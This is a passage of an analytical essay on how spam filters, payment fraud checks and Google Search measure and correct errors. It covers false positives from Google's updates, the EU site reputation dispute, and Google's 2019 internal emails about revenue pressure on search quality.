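Most published error rates come from the providers themselves, and the most recent ones don't always cover both kinds of error. Google has claimed since at least 2022 that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware (Kumaran, 2022). The latest version of the claim, in Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), mentions only phishing and malware. The most recent false-positive figure found for Gmail is from Van Allen's *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (2015). Microsoft's rates come from Redmondmag's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025). The last row of the table comes from an independent test, Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026).

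| System and date | Who measured it | Bad mail stopped | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, July 2015 | Google | 99.9% of spam | Under 0.05% |
| Gmail, September 2025 | Google | Over 99.9% of phishing and malware | No figure |
| Microsoft Defender for Office 365, July 2025 | Microsoft | All but 0.003% of malicious mail | 0.001% |
| Microsoft 365 basic filtering, May 2026 | Virus Bulletin | 99.58% of spam, all phishing | 1.3% |

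Someone who receives 20 wanted messages a day would lose about one every 14 years to a spam filter with a false positive rate of 0.001%, one every 100 days at 0.05%, and about one every four days at 1.3%.

Virus Bulletin's 1.3% comes from 5 mistakes in 376 legitimate messages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. The test also used Microsoft's basic filtering without Defender, and Virus Bulletin warned readers not to draw conclusions about Microsoft 365 in general. Even so, the gap between 1.3% and the self-reported 0.001% is a reason to doubt that every customer gets the lower rate.

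The detection rates also obscure how much unwanted mail gets through. Kumaran put Gmail's blocked mail at nearly 15 billion messages a day in 2023. If that was 99.9% of all unwanted mail, about 15 million unwanted messages still got through every day. How to interpret Microsoft's 0.003% depends on the denominator. If malicious mail is 1% of all mail, missing 0.003% of all messages would mean missing 0.3% of the malicious ones.

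Email providers can also remove messages after delivery. Microsoft (2026) compared Defender with products that other companies sell to run on top of it, and reported that Defender accounted for 96% of the malicious mail that the combined systems removed from inboxes between February and April 2026. Microsoft was comparing itself with its rivals, and the figure doesn't measure how much harm the messages did before they were removed. But it shows that a provider can sometimes correct a filtering mistake before anyone reads the message.

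Language models threaten filters because they can write a different, fluent message for every recipient. Lowd and Meek warned in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of good words into plausible sentences. Email providers now use language models to block spam too. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* said in December 2024 that a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware blocked 20% more spam, and that users had reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier.

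These figures don't measure how well filters catch spam written by language models, because they don't separate it from other spam. The steady claim of "more than 99.9%" is also little help, because it would still be true if the share of bad mail that gets through doubled from 0.04% to 0.08%. Sender reputation is a better reason for cautious optimism because it doesn't depend on the text. A perfectly written message from a domain with a bad history can still go to the spam folder.

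### Fraud as a share of payments

Banks and card companies score payments for signs of fraud, such as an unusual amount or country, and decline or question the suspicious ones. The losses are easier to count than those from spam because they are sums of money. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, put fraud at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024, or one euro in 50,000. The report covers the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

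| Year | Value of fraud | Share of payment value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €3.4 billion | About 0.002% |
| 2023 | €3.5 billion | About 0.002% |
| 2024 | €4.2 billion | About 0.002% |

The earlier totals come from The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses*. Three years is a short series, and the share could have changed substantially within it, since any figure from about 0.0015% to 0.0025% rounds to 0.002%. The two authorities' total for 2022 also differs between reports. NoCash's *Payment fraud reported by the industry across the EEA amounted to €4.3bn* (2024) gave it as €4.3 billion, nearly €1 billion more than their later report.

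The overall share is so low partly because large transfers between businesses make up much of the total value. NoCash reports that card fraud rose from 0.026% of value in the first half of 2022 to 0.031% a year later. The later rate is about one euro in 3,200, which is still small but about 15 times the overall rate.

### When the right person makes the wrong payment

European rules now require *strong customer authentication* for many electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity in two different ways, for instance with a password and a code sent to their phone. A thief who has only the card number can no longer complete such a payment.

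Strong authentication seems to have reduced the thefts it was meant to stop. Banque de France's *ECB and EBA publish joint report on payment fraud* reported in 2024 that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, especially for cards. Card fraud rates were also ten times higher when the other party was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. Those payments may be riskier for other reasons, so authentication probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

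A criminal who can't pass a bank's authentication checks can persuade the account holder to pass them. The criminal calls, claims to be from the bank's security team, and says the customer's savings are in danger unless the customer moves them to a "safe" account. The customer logs in, enters the code and sends the money. Every check succeeds because the right person is making the payment. Authentication is a proxy for whether the customer really wants the payment, but here the customer authenticates a payment they wouldn't want if they knew who was receiving it.

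Tricks of this kind accounted for 57% of the value of fraud in credit transfers (payments sent directly from a bank account) in the first half of 2023, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *A deep dive into payment fraud in the EU*. In 2024, credit-transfer fraud made up €2.5 billion of the €4.2 billion fraud total and card fraud €1.3 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. The European Banking Authority says that strong authentication still works against the frauds that were common when the law took effect, but that manipulation of payers is increasing and needs new defenses.

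Displacement is a reasonable name for this, although the totals can't show that the same criminals switched methods. Scams might have grown anyway as more people banked online. Published accounts also disagree about how much fraud grew in 2024. A&O Shearman reports that credit-transfer fraud rose by 24% and card fraud by 4%, while FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that losses rose by 16% and 29% respectively. In both accounts, total fraud increased while the authentication kept working as designed.

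### Four conditions for correction

Email, payments and search differ in how well they support correction.

| | Email spam | Payment fraud | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon someone sees an error | At once for spam in the inbox, perhaps never for good mail in the spam folder | At once for a declined payment, usually days or weeks for a theft | Sometimes at once for an obvious spam page, perhaps never for a plausible one or a missing good one |
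| Who labels it | The recipient | The account holder, and then the bank | Paid raters and searchers' clicks, for a small or indirect sample |
| How sharply defined the target is | Fairly sharply, by what the recipient wants | Sharply for stolen cards, less so for scams | Loosely, since usefulness depends on the searcher and the alternatives |
| Who pays for a mistake | Recipients and legitimate senders | Often the bank or shop for stolen cards, mostly the customer for scams | Searchers and the sites that should have ranked higher |

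Email providers learn fastest about spam they fail to block. Gmail users complained within hours when a fault disrupted spam filtering (Gulf News, *Google says Gmail issue is fixed*). Google can also respond quickly to false positives when its filters produce many at once. In January 2009, Gmail's malware filters sent legitimate mail to spam folders between 6 and 8 a.m., and Taylor (2009), in *This morning's spam filter issue*, announced the same day that Google expected to move the mail back within a day. A single lost message is harder to notice, and Graham pointed out that better filters make this worse because people stop checking a spam folder that almost never contains anything they want.

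Recipients are good judges of what they want, but their labels aren't perfect. Lowd and Meek had to allow a false positive rate of 10% in their tests, partly because users had mislabeled messages or disagreed about what counted as spam. Attackers can also corrupt the labels. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which misleading training messages made a filter block more legitimate mail. Nelson and others found in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable. Such attacks should be harder against large providers, which have many more reports than that filter had.

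People also disagree about whether some email is spam. Microsoft's comparison found that, over a year, the add-on products improved filtering of promotional and bulk mail by an average of 15%, but improved filtering of malicious mail by only 0.29%. There was little room for improvement on malicious mail, which everyone agrees is unwanted, and more on mail such as newsletters, which some recipients want and others consider junk. Graham's solution was to let each user decide what counts as spam. Search engines can do this only partly, because most people search for a given thing once or twice and never tell the engine whether the answer was any good.

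Payment fraud has the clearest target and, for stolen cards, the best incentives. A customer either made a purchase or didn't, and European law generally makes the bank refund payments the customer didn't authorize, so the bank knows the cost of each failure and saves money by preventing it. Much of this doesn't hold for scams, because the customer authorized the payment and may not discover the deception for weeks. FStech reports that users bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because of scams.

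### Why a low fraud rate says little about search

A fraud rate of 0.002% leaves out legitimate payments that banks decline and the time customers spend proving who they are, so it doesn't show that fraud detection works almost perfectly. A bank could reduce fraud to zero by refusing every payment. The rate puts a limit on one kind of error, whereas the tracking gap in search includes both the bad pages an engine shows and the good ones it hides.

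In search, a missed spam page can also displace a good one, because pages compete for a few places. Suppose 10,000 spam pages target the same query and the engine catches 99.9% of them. The remaining ten could fill the first page of results if they score well enough, and they may well be the pages whose owners worked hardest on the ranking. An email filter with the same detection rate would let through one in every thousand spam messages, but the good mail would still arrive. Similarly, a bank judges each payment separately, so missing one fraud doesn't block the next customer's purchase.

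Payment fraud is also easier to contain because its losses are monetary. Losses on a stolen card can't exceed its limit, and a bank can lower that limit while it looks for a better solution. The harm from following bad medical advice in a search result may have no such limit, and no monthly statement would show it. Search losses could still be small, but showing that would require evidence from search itself.

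Payment fraud itself gives a reason for doubt. Banks contained stolen-card fraud best where the law required strong authentication. Victims of that fraud could recognize the error, and the bank often had to pay for it. Criminals then turned more to payments that customers made themselves, where the banks' target was less clear and the customer usually bore the loss. Someone who buys a bad kettle because of a faked review is much more like the scam victim than the stolen-card victim. They chose the page and made the purchase themselves, and they may never learn that the tests described in the review didn't take place.

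## Legitimate sites harmed by corrections

The owner of a wrongly demoted website can complain to the search company, but so can a spammer, and the company may struggle to tell them apart. A bank can correct a wrongly declined payment more easily, because the customer can call and confirm the purchase. Searchers can't help much, because they don't know which pages are missing from their results.

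### How many honest sites a good filter demotes

Suppose there are a million sites and 5% of them are spam. A filter catches 95% of the spam sites and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It demotes 57,000 sites, of which 47,500 are spam and 9,500 are honest. Despite the 1% error rate, one in six demoted sites is honest, because honest sites outnumber spam sites 19 to 1.

The engineers can make the filter more lenient or stricter:

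| Filter | Spam sites missed | Honest sites demoted | Honest share of demotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of spam, flags 0.2% of honest sites | 10,000 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Catches 95% of spam, flags 1% of honest sites | 2,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| Catches 99% of spam, flags 3% of honest sites | 500 | 28,500 | 37% |

The second filter catches 7,500 more spam sites than the first and demotes 7,600 more honest ones. The third catches only 2,000 more spam sites than the second and demotes another 19,000 honest ones.

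The share of the second filter's demotions that are mistakes also rises as spammers give up. If only 1% of sites are spam, the filter demotes 9,500 spam sites and 9,900 honest ones, so more than half of its demotions are mistakes.

### Why mistakes last longer in search

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees which sites are honest. That is reasonable for a site that sells counterfeit handbags, but Google designed its helpful content system to assess how useful sites were, which is a matter of degree and opinion. Engineers have to decide which demotions were wrong before they can count false positives.

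One wrong judgment can also affect hundreds of pages. Google generally presumes that individual pages, including new ones, match the overall quality of their domain, according to a Google help page reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026).

Finally, site owners may have to wait a long time for Google to reconsider. When somebody asked how soon a repaired site could recover from the September 2023 helpful content update, Google's John Mueller replied that "bigger changes would be visible when the next core updates happen", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2024). The next one came in August 2024, 11 months after the helpful content update. A wrongly demoted site that lost half of its 10,000 monthly visits for those 11 months would lose 55,000 visits.

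### The publishers who lost their traffic

Ready Steady Cut, a British entertainment site, lost half its traffic overnight after the September 2023 update and laid off its writing team of about 20 people, according to PPC Land's summary of BBC reporting. Ready Steady Cut (2024) published charts comparing its decline with the dates of Google's updates. HouseFresh, a small household-product review site, lost 91% of its Google traffic after the March 2024 core update (Search Engine Land, *Small review site lost 91% of its Google traffic*). HouseFresh had already complained that big media brands were outranking it.

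The timing is good evidence that Google's changes caused these losses, but it doesn't show that Google was wrong to demote the sites. SISTRIX, a company that tracks how visible sites are in search results, found that many domains lost visibility in the September update and few gained. A system designed to demote unhelpful content would be expected to produce this pattern whether or not it demoted the right sites.

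Some of the sites that lost traffic may have been less useful than their owners believed. Press Gazette reported in 2023 that the news sites with the heaviest losses tended to be those that had pursued a large audience, often with explainers written for search. Sites with fewer advertisements reported smaller losses. Google also released a spam update and a core update that October, so a site that declined over several weeks might have lost traffic for more than one reason.

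Zyppy's *Winning & Losing Big Google Updates* compared 50 sites that had gained or lost in the 2023 updates to see which page features correlated with success. Author boxes did not. The study could not establish causation, and it noted that almost nobody had yet worked out how to recover.

Google said it hadn't specifically targeted publishers. In 2024, it invited some of the affected site owners to a meeting. According to Hobo Web, an SEO consultancy, Google told them that their losses had little to do with their content. PPC Land reports that Google acknowledged the harm to good sites and said it was unintended, but offered no immediate remedy. Attendees also said that one product manager had only recently learned what "HCU", the industry's abbreviation for the helpful content update, meant. These accounts come from people who had lost their businesses or much of their income. If they are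 accurate, some of the people responsible for Google's products knew little about the mistake until the site owners described it.

### How much came back

The best measurements of recovery come from Glenn Gabe, an SEO consultant who tracked sites hit hard by the September 2023 update. All 384 sites on his list were still down heavily at the end of June 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Some Sites Hit By Google Helpful Content Update Seeing Small Lifts* (2024). Search Engine Roundtable's *22% Of Sites Hit By Google's Helpful Content Update Are Up 20%+* (2024) reported that by November, 88 of about 400 had grown by at least 20% since the August core update.

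A site that loses 80% of its traffic and then grows by 20% is still 76% below where it started. Gabe described full recoveries as an anomaly, and many of the sites that surged later fell back.

GSQi, Gabe's consultancy, reported that more sites improved with the June 2025 core update, including some that had disappeared from the results entirely. Search Engine Roundtable described these recoveries as partial and probably the first for many of the sites. HouseFresh also regained traffic. These examples show that Google's systems changed their assessment of some sites after nearly two years, but they don't establish a recovery rate for 2026.

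Gabe chose sites because they had lost traffic, not because an independent judge had found them useful, so we can't tell from his list how many demotions were false positives. A site that recovered without changing would be better evidence, since it would suggest that Google had revised its judgment. But most owners can't leave their sites alone for a year. Pickr's owner, who wrote Search Engine Land's *5 things that led to a Google HCU recovery*, made dozens of improvements before traffic rose on the first day of the August 2024 update, and traffic returned only to its level before March 2024. The improvements may have helped, or Google may have stopped misjudging the site.

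### Losses to AI answers

A site can also lose visitors without Google ranking it lower. Suppose a page appears in 10,000 searches a month and 5% of searchers click on it, giving it 500 visits. If Google puts an AI answer above the results and only 3% now click, the page gets 300 visits. If Google instead moves the page to a lower position where 3% click, it also gets 300. Both cases look the same on the owner's traffic chart, but only the second can be a false positive, so the owner has to check whether the page's position changed.

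The first losses after the September 2023 update came before Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024. AI Overviews therefore can't have caused those losses, though they may be part of the reason traffic stayed low afterwards.

In France, the effects of spam updates and AI answers are harder to separate. Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode there on July 22, 2026, and five organizations representing publishers and digital marketers complained to the European Commission on October 29. According to Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google*, publishers had compared their traffic before and after the launch, and sources close to the case said it had generally fallen, though by very different amounts. The publishers also believed that AI Overviews had pushed media brands lower in the results. But two of Google's spam updates started within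 about two months of the launch, so a simple before-and-after comparison could include their effects too.

### Bad links as a weapon

False positives can also be caused deliberately. If a search engine demotes sites that have bought links, someone can buy junk links to a rival's site to get it demoted, because the engine can detect the links but not who paid for them.

Suppose the engine detects 80% of bought links. Each link it misses adds 1 point to a site's score, and each one it detects subtracts a penalty p. Someone who buys links for their own site gains 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × p points per link on average, so the penalty must be at least 0.25 points to cancel the gain. But a saboteur who buys links to a rival's site wants them to be detected, so they can choose the most blatant ones and take the full 0.25 points off the rival's score with each.

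If the engine ignores the links it recognizes, p is zero and the saboteur achieves nothing. But this also weakens deterrence, since someone buying links for their own site now gains 0.2 points per link. Any penalty that deters the buyer also lets the saboteur harm other sites, unless the engine can find out who arranged the links.

Google's disavow tool, which lets a site's owner submit a list of links for Google to ignore, reduced the problem while Google still relied on demotion. Owners still had to discover the attack and sort the junk links from the good ones, and those who rejected good links by mistake could lower their own ranking. Since revising Penguin in 2016, Google has mostly ignored bad links automatically, which protects owners who have never heard of the tool.

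Google's systems can still discount genuine links by mistake. The site then loses a benefit it earned, and an outsider would find it hard to tell that the links weren't spam. It is also hard to know how common sabotage was, because an owner whose own links had led to a demotion had a strong reason to blame a rival.

### The European Commission's case

The most prominent dispute about false positives concerns Google's policy on site reputation abuse, which targets third-party pages that exploit a host site's reputation. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European Commission in April 2025, according to RTÉ. Berry (2025) reported in *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim* that the Commission opened an investigation on November 13. The Digital Markets Act, a European law on large online platforms, requires Google to rank sites on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory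 terms. The Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking this law.

The European Commission said Google's anti-spam policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites" (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, 2025). Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy*, recounts examples from the head of a British publishers' association. One publisher dropped its outside coupon suppliers and brought the work in-house, but Google penalized it anyway and its coupon traffic never recovered. Google also treated freelancers as third parties, so publishers didn't know how much freelance work they could safely use.

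Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* called the investigation misguided. It argued that paid-for pages mislead searchers and Google's systems by appearing to be the host site's own content. Google said that many smaller creators supported the policy and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

According to PPC Land, the small review site HouseFresh credited the policy with having "levelled the playing field" in product reviews, so a small reviewer can gain when a newspaper loses traffic. Unlike Google, the Commission was asking whether publishers were treated fairly. The tracking gap depends on what searchers get, so a sponsored section can be a lawful way to fund journalism and still rank higher than it deserves.

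Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reports that Google offered to adjust the policy for European news sites in May 2026. Google changed its enforcement in August, before the Commission had decided. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, from August 30, manual penalties under the policy would no longer affect results shown to people in the European Economic Area (EEA). Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that it eventually ranks on its own merits. Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor its replacement. The original policy remains in force outside the EEA.

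Mistakes do less harm when Google separates pages from their host site's reputation than when it penalizes them. Suppose the host's reputation adds 4 points to every page on its site. A payday loan page worth 2 points then scores 6, and a useful coupon page worth 6 scores 10. If a penalty reduces both to zero, searchers lose a useful page. If Google separates them from the host, they score 2 and 6, their actual worth. Like ignoring bought links, this removes an undeserved benefit without adding a punishment. The drawback is that, according to Google, a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals.

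Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that the same page can now rank in Berlin but be missing from search results in Boston. This would give researchers an unusual chance to test the penalty by asking people to judge both sets of results without knowing which is which.

### Who can appeal

When a Google reviewer imposes a manual penalty on a site, Google notifies the owner, who can ask it to reconsider. An owner who fixes the problem, even by hiding the offending pages from search, still has to tell Google. Google warns that moving the pages elsewhere on the same domain may look like evasion and lead to broader action against the site. For sites in the European Economic Area, Google has now promised quick answers and fuller reasons, and eligible sites can take a dispute to mediation.

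Owners can't file these requests against an automated demotion. They have to change their sites and wait, possibly for months, until Google's systems recognize the improvement. After the June 2026 spam update, one commenter quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported an 80% drop in traffic and insisted that they hadn't spammed. Nobody outside Google can easily check this claim. Britain's new feedback process won't lead Google to reconsider individual pages.

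Sites that a human reviewer has already looked at, and publishers large enough to interest a regulator, therefore have the best chance of being heard, while small publishers whose sites were demoted automatically got only a meeting.

### When less spam means worse results

A correction can widen the tracking gap even when it looks like a complete success by the amount of spam removed. Suppose the ten results for a search about descaling kettles have an average usefulness of 6.8, while the ten best pages on the web average 8.0. Google removes 20 spam pages, but 19 of them were too far down for anyone to see. The other was rated 1, and a page rated 6 takes its place. The same correction wrongly demotes two small sites whose pages were rated 10 and 9, and two pages rated 5 replace them. The average falls to 6.4, and the tracking gap grows from 1.2 to 1.6.

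The filter from the start of this section could easily have the same effect. It demotes five spam sites for every honest one, but earlier defenses will already have pushed most spam down the results. If only a tenth of the spam sites and half of the honest ones were visible to searchers, the filter would remove 4,750 visible sites of each kind. Searchers would then benefit only if the spam was worse than its replacements by more than the honest sites were better than theirs.

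The harm can also become permanent. If the owners of the two demoted kettle sites close them, Google can't restore their pages when it corrects its mistake. If the next two best pages are each rated 7, the ten best pages now average 7.5 instead of 8.0. The results still average 6.4, so the tracking gap shrinks from 1.6 to 1.1, although searchers are no better off. Comparing search results with the best pages that still exist will therefore miss some of the damage.

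## The search engine's own commercial interests

A search company can leave a tracking gap open for two reasons. Its engineers may not see the gap, as when a filter wrongly hides a good site and searchers don't know it is missing. Or they may see it, but the company earns more by leaving it open. Better measurement helps only with the first problem and could make the second worse, since a company that measures quality precisely can also work out how much of it to give up to increase its earnings.

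### Brin and Page on advertising

Google's founders described the conflict while Google was still a university project. In an appendix to their 1998 paper, Brin and Page reported that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage for searches on the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement for the same search. A better engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary and might have lost the income from it.

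Suppose 1,000 people search for the airline, and the airline pays $1 for each click on its advertisement. If its homepage is the first unpaid result, perhaps 100 people click the advertisement anyway. If the homepage is missing, perhaps 600 do, and the engine earns an extra $500 from a fault its engineers could easily fix. The paid links in Berman and Katona's model have a similar effect. They help searchers get past a poor unpaid result, but they also earn the engine money from its own mistake.

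Brin and Page expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One of the top results for "cellular phone" in their prototype was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought an engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

Brin and Page also considered how much bias users would accept. OpenText, an early search engine, reportedly sold companies the top places for particular queries. This caused an uproar, and OpenText didn't survive as a search engine. An engine could instead add a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from their competitors' scores. Brin and Page thought the market would probably tolerate this, because even experts find it hard to evaluate a search engine. They proposed a competitive, transparent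 engine run by academics, but Google became a company that depends on advertising revenue.

### Why an engine might keep its results good anyway

Users can switch to another search engine. If a change worsens the results but raises revenue per user by 10%, the company's total revenue falls once more than about 9% of its users leave.

Google has a commercial reason to answer even questions that earn it nothing. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, agreed in testimony quoted by the US Department of Justice that Google answers noncommercial queries in the hope that the same people will later make commercial ones. Someone who gets a bad answer about epilepsy may use another search engine when they next want to buy a kettle.

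But advertising income can rise immediately, while users may take years to leave. Suppose a change raises revenue per user by 5% and makes 1% of the remaining users leave every quarter.

| Quarter after the change | Revenue that quarter, compared with no change | Total gain so far, as a share of one normal quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.0% | +4.0% |
| 4 | +0.9% | +9.6% |
| 8 | −3.1% | +3.1% |
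| 12 | −6.9% | −19.0% |

The company is ahead for two years and then falls further behind every quarter. A manager who has to meet this quarter's forecast would be tempted to make the change, even though it is bad for both the company and searchers.

### What the court found in 2024

In August 2024, Judge Mehta had to decide whether Google had enough power over the search market to ignore its rivals. His ruling discusses a 2020 internal Google study, which he took to show that Google could make its search product significantly worse without losing search revenue.

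This finding weakens one part of the argument from repeated correction, the claim that the risk of losing users pushes a search company to keep its proxy on target. If Google could make its results significantly worse without losing revenue, that pressure was weak in 2020. But revenue can stay steady while searchers become less satisfied, and a study of existing alternatives can't show how many people would leave for a better one that appears later.

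The ruling also found that Google had used its power over advertisers. The US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides made after the ruling, quotes the finding that Google had been "charging supracompetitive prices for general search text ads", or prices higher than competition would allow. The judge also wrote that "Google's text ads product has degraded in two ways". Advertisers got less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and they could no longer opt out of keyword matching. In testimony that the Department of Justice used in its closing slides, Google vice president Adam Juda said the company was coming up with "better prices or more fair prices", but accepted that the new prices were higher.

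Google argued at trial that it had won about 90% of the market by offering a better product. A spokesperson also said that neither Google's advertising systems nor the advertisements shown for a query affect the unpaid results, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report on the trial. Search Engine Journal quotes an earlier denial that Google worsens results to get people to click on advertisements.

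Google's statement could be true and searchers could still be worse off. If Google puts four advertisements above the unpaid results instead of two, the order of those results doesn't change, but the best page moves further down the screen. A measure of ranking quality based only on the unpaid list would not include this change.

The 2020 study is evidence that Google could have lowered quality for searchers without losing revenue, but it doesn't show that Google did so. The degraded product in the ruling was the one Google sold to advertisers. To show that Google deliberately gave searchers worse results, we would need evidence that it decided to do so, or that it kept a harmful change because the change made money. The most relevant trial documents date from 2019.

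### The dispute of 2019

In early February 2019, Google's search executives were arguing about a company goal to increase commercial queries by 2% that year. The number of queries is a poor proxy for how well a search engine works. Suppose 1,000 people each have a question, and everyone whose first search fails searches once more. They make 1,200 queries if the first search works for 80% of them, and 1,500 if it works for only 50%. A drop in the success rate from 80% to just under 78% would be enough to increase queries by 2%.

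Shashi Thakur, a search executive, compared Google to a shopping mall that wants people to come back often but also wants each visit to be efficient. He wrote that helping people finish sooner could mean fewer queries in the short term, even if it brought more later. Nick Fox, another executive, compared search to a factory in which the advertising team was responsible for the price of each widget and the search team for the number of widgets. The advertising team thought the search team wasn't doing enough, but Fox's instinct was that the search team had the right approach. He observed that the advertising team's approach had produced strong revenue growth and had also led to two and a half screens of advertisements on mobile phones.

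On February 5, 2019, the advertising executive Jerry Dischler declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue. Fisher (2019), of the Chrome browser team, forwarded his email to the head of search the same day. In it, Dischler blamed slow growth in queries, late launches of features that would bring in revenue, and weak demand from some advertisers. He asked the search and Chrome teams to investigate the slow growth in queries. He also wrote that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue, and asked the recipients to keep the message to themselves.

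Ben Gomes, the head of search, objected. In an email thread titled "Getting ridiculous", Gomes (2019) wrote that "we are getting too close to the money". He was willing to have his team investigate why queries had fallen, but not to have it help make up lost revenue, and he worried that growth had become "all we are thinking about".

The emergency ended in mid-March, but Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, told Gomes that queries were still weak. Gomes drafted a reply pointing out that his team could easily increase queries in ways that hurt users, such as by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. He also complained that most new staff had gone to projects aimed at growth and that research might be suffering.

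The Justice Department used these emails to argue that Google had drawn its search team into raising revenue. In its closing slides, the department called the code yellow "a call for more revenue". Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was 'too involved with ads'* took a similar view, that Google had done what was best for its profits as well as what it thought best for users.

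Testifying as Google's witness, Gomes gave the other reading of the draft. He said he had been listing things "we would never do", and that he never sent it to Raghavan. The Star reports that the two men met and agreed to replace queries as a metric with one based on groups of queries. By this account, people inside Google recognized a bad proxy and corrected it. But Gomes left his position about a year later, and Raghavan eventually ran both search and advertising.

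Both readings fit the emails. There was real pressure and real resistance to it, but nothing in the February and March emails shows that Google made its results worse.

### The address bar

In a second set of emails, from April and May, Google employees discussed a more concrete proposal, to undo a change to Chrome's address bar. The change, made seven months earlier, had reduced the number of searches people made, and the advertising team wanted those searches back. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed undoing it would be "worse for users and product usability". When Google tried this on a small group, some users noticed and called it a bug. Sabharwal offered other changes that he expected to increase searches without making Chrome worse.

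That wasn't enough for the advertising team. Dischler (2019) wrote that revenue was short of the plan and asked, "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" He raised the possibility of undoing the change again, though he said he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and didn't want to poison any team's culture. The emails end before the question is settled.

Dischler also asked about "ranking tweaks". The thread is about Chrome, so he probably meant the order of suggestions in the address bar, not altering search results for money. He also said that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive", which is more relevant to search itself. Gomes had said three months earlier that his team shouldn't help with lost revenue. A layout can raise revenue without making the results worse, so this doesn't settle whether searchers lost anything.

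Sabharwal wrote that if his team had known how much the change would reduce searches, it probably wouldn't have launched it until it could balance the loss with other launches. Such a policy delays improvements that lose money until other changes make up the difference, without requiring anyone to make the product worse. Searchers would find the delay almost impossible to detect because they have never seen the improvement.

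### Abuses that pay the engine

Removing some kinds of spam may also cost a search engine more money than removing others. A site that sells counterfeit handbags pays the engine nothing to appear in the unpaid results, and brand owners complain about it. But if the search company supplies the advertisements on a mass-produced article and keeps part of the income, it may lose some of that income by removing the article from its results.

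Suppose such a page earns its owner 2 cents a visit and the advertising network keeps another cent. After 250 visits, the owner has made $5 and the network $2.50. If the search company owns the network, demoting a million of these pages could cost it up to $2.5 million. The cost would be lower if counted in full, because some of the replacement pages would also carry its advertisements.

Google's Panda update demoted content farms that depended on advertising, which is hard to explain if Google always put advertising income first. But it doesn't show that Google treats all spam alike. A fair test would compare spam pages of similar quality, some with Google's advertisements and some with another network's, and measure how long each group kept its rankings. If the pages with Google's advertisements lasted longer, either Google is tolerating them or they are harder to catch for some other reason.

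There is better evidence that Google left a known problem with its advertising uncorrected when no competitor was forcing it to act. In April 2016, Dischler wrote that "we never really had market pressure to clean up advertising". Digiday describes the exchange as one with colleagues who seemed to be lobbying for improvements to the unpaid results.

### AI assistants and AI answers

AI assistants may now supply some of that pressure, because people can ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine. In the earlier example, a harmful change kept the company ahead for two years when 1% of users left each quarter. If assistants raised that rate to 4%, the company would be behind by the second quarter. The 2020 study predates these assistants, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would leave today.

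Google's AI answers create a new version of the 2019 dispute. A good answer can end a search at the first query and give the user less reason to click on anything, including an advertisement. Search Engine Roundtable reported in November 2026 that advertisements in AI Mode were earning less than traditional search advertisements. If an ordinary search earned 5 cents and the same question in AI Mode earned 3, Google would make more money by withholding AI Mode, unless doing so sent more than 40% of those searches to a rival.

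Google hasn't held back its AI answers. According to Search Engine Roundtable, AI Overviews appeared on more than 80% of Google searches by November 2026. Competition is a plausible reason, though Google may also expect AI answers to earn more eventually. Its advertising revenue still grew by 10.5% in the latest results, but total revenue grew by 25%, so advertising made up a smaller share of revenue than a year before.

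Competition protects searchers only from faults they notice. They may switch assistants after an answer full of obvious mistakes, but they have no reason to switch if they don't notice that a planted sentence or a commercial arrangement led the assistant to recommend a slightly worse kettle. An assistant that depended on advertising would also have the conflict that Brin and Page described. Google has tested mixing sponsored products with other products in AI Mode, which would make advertisements harder to scroll past than in a separate block at the top.

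AI answers also change how much Google gains from sending people to other sites. One study found a click-through rate of 0.9% for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A publisher that gets almost no visitors may stop writing the pages that the answers depend on. That would harm Google only slowly, and would also harm every rival that uses the same pages, whereas Google alone would bear any loss from sending publishers more traffic.

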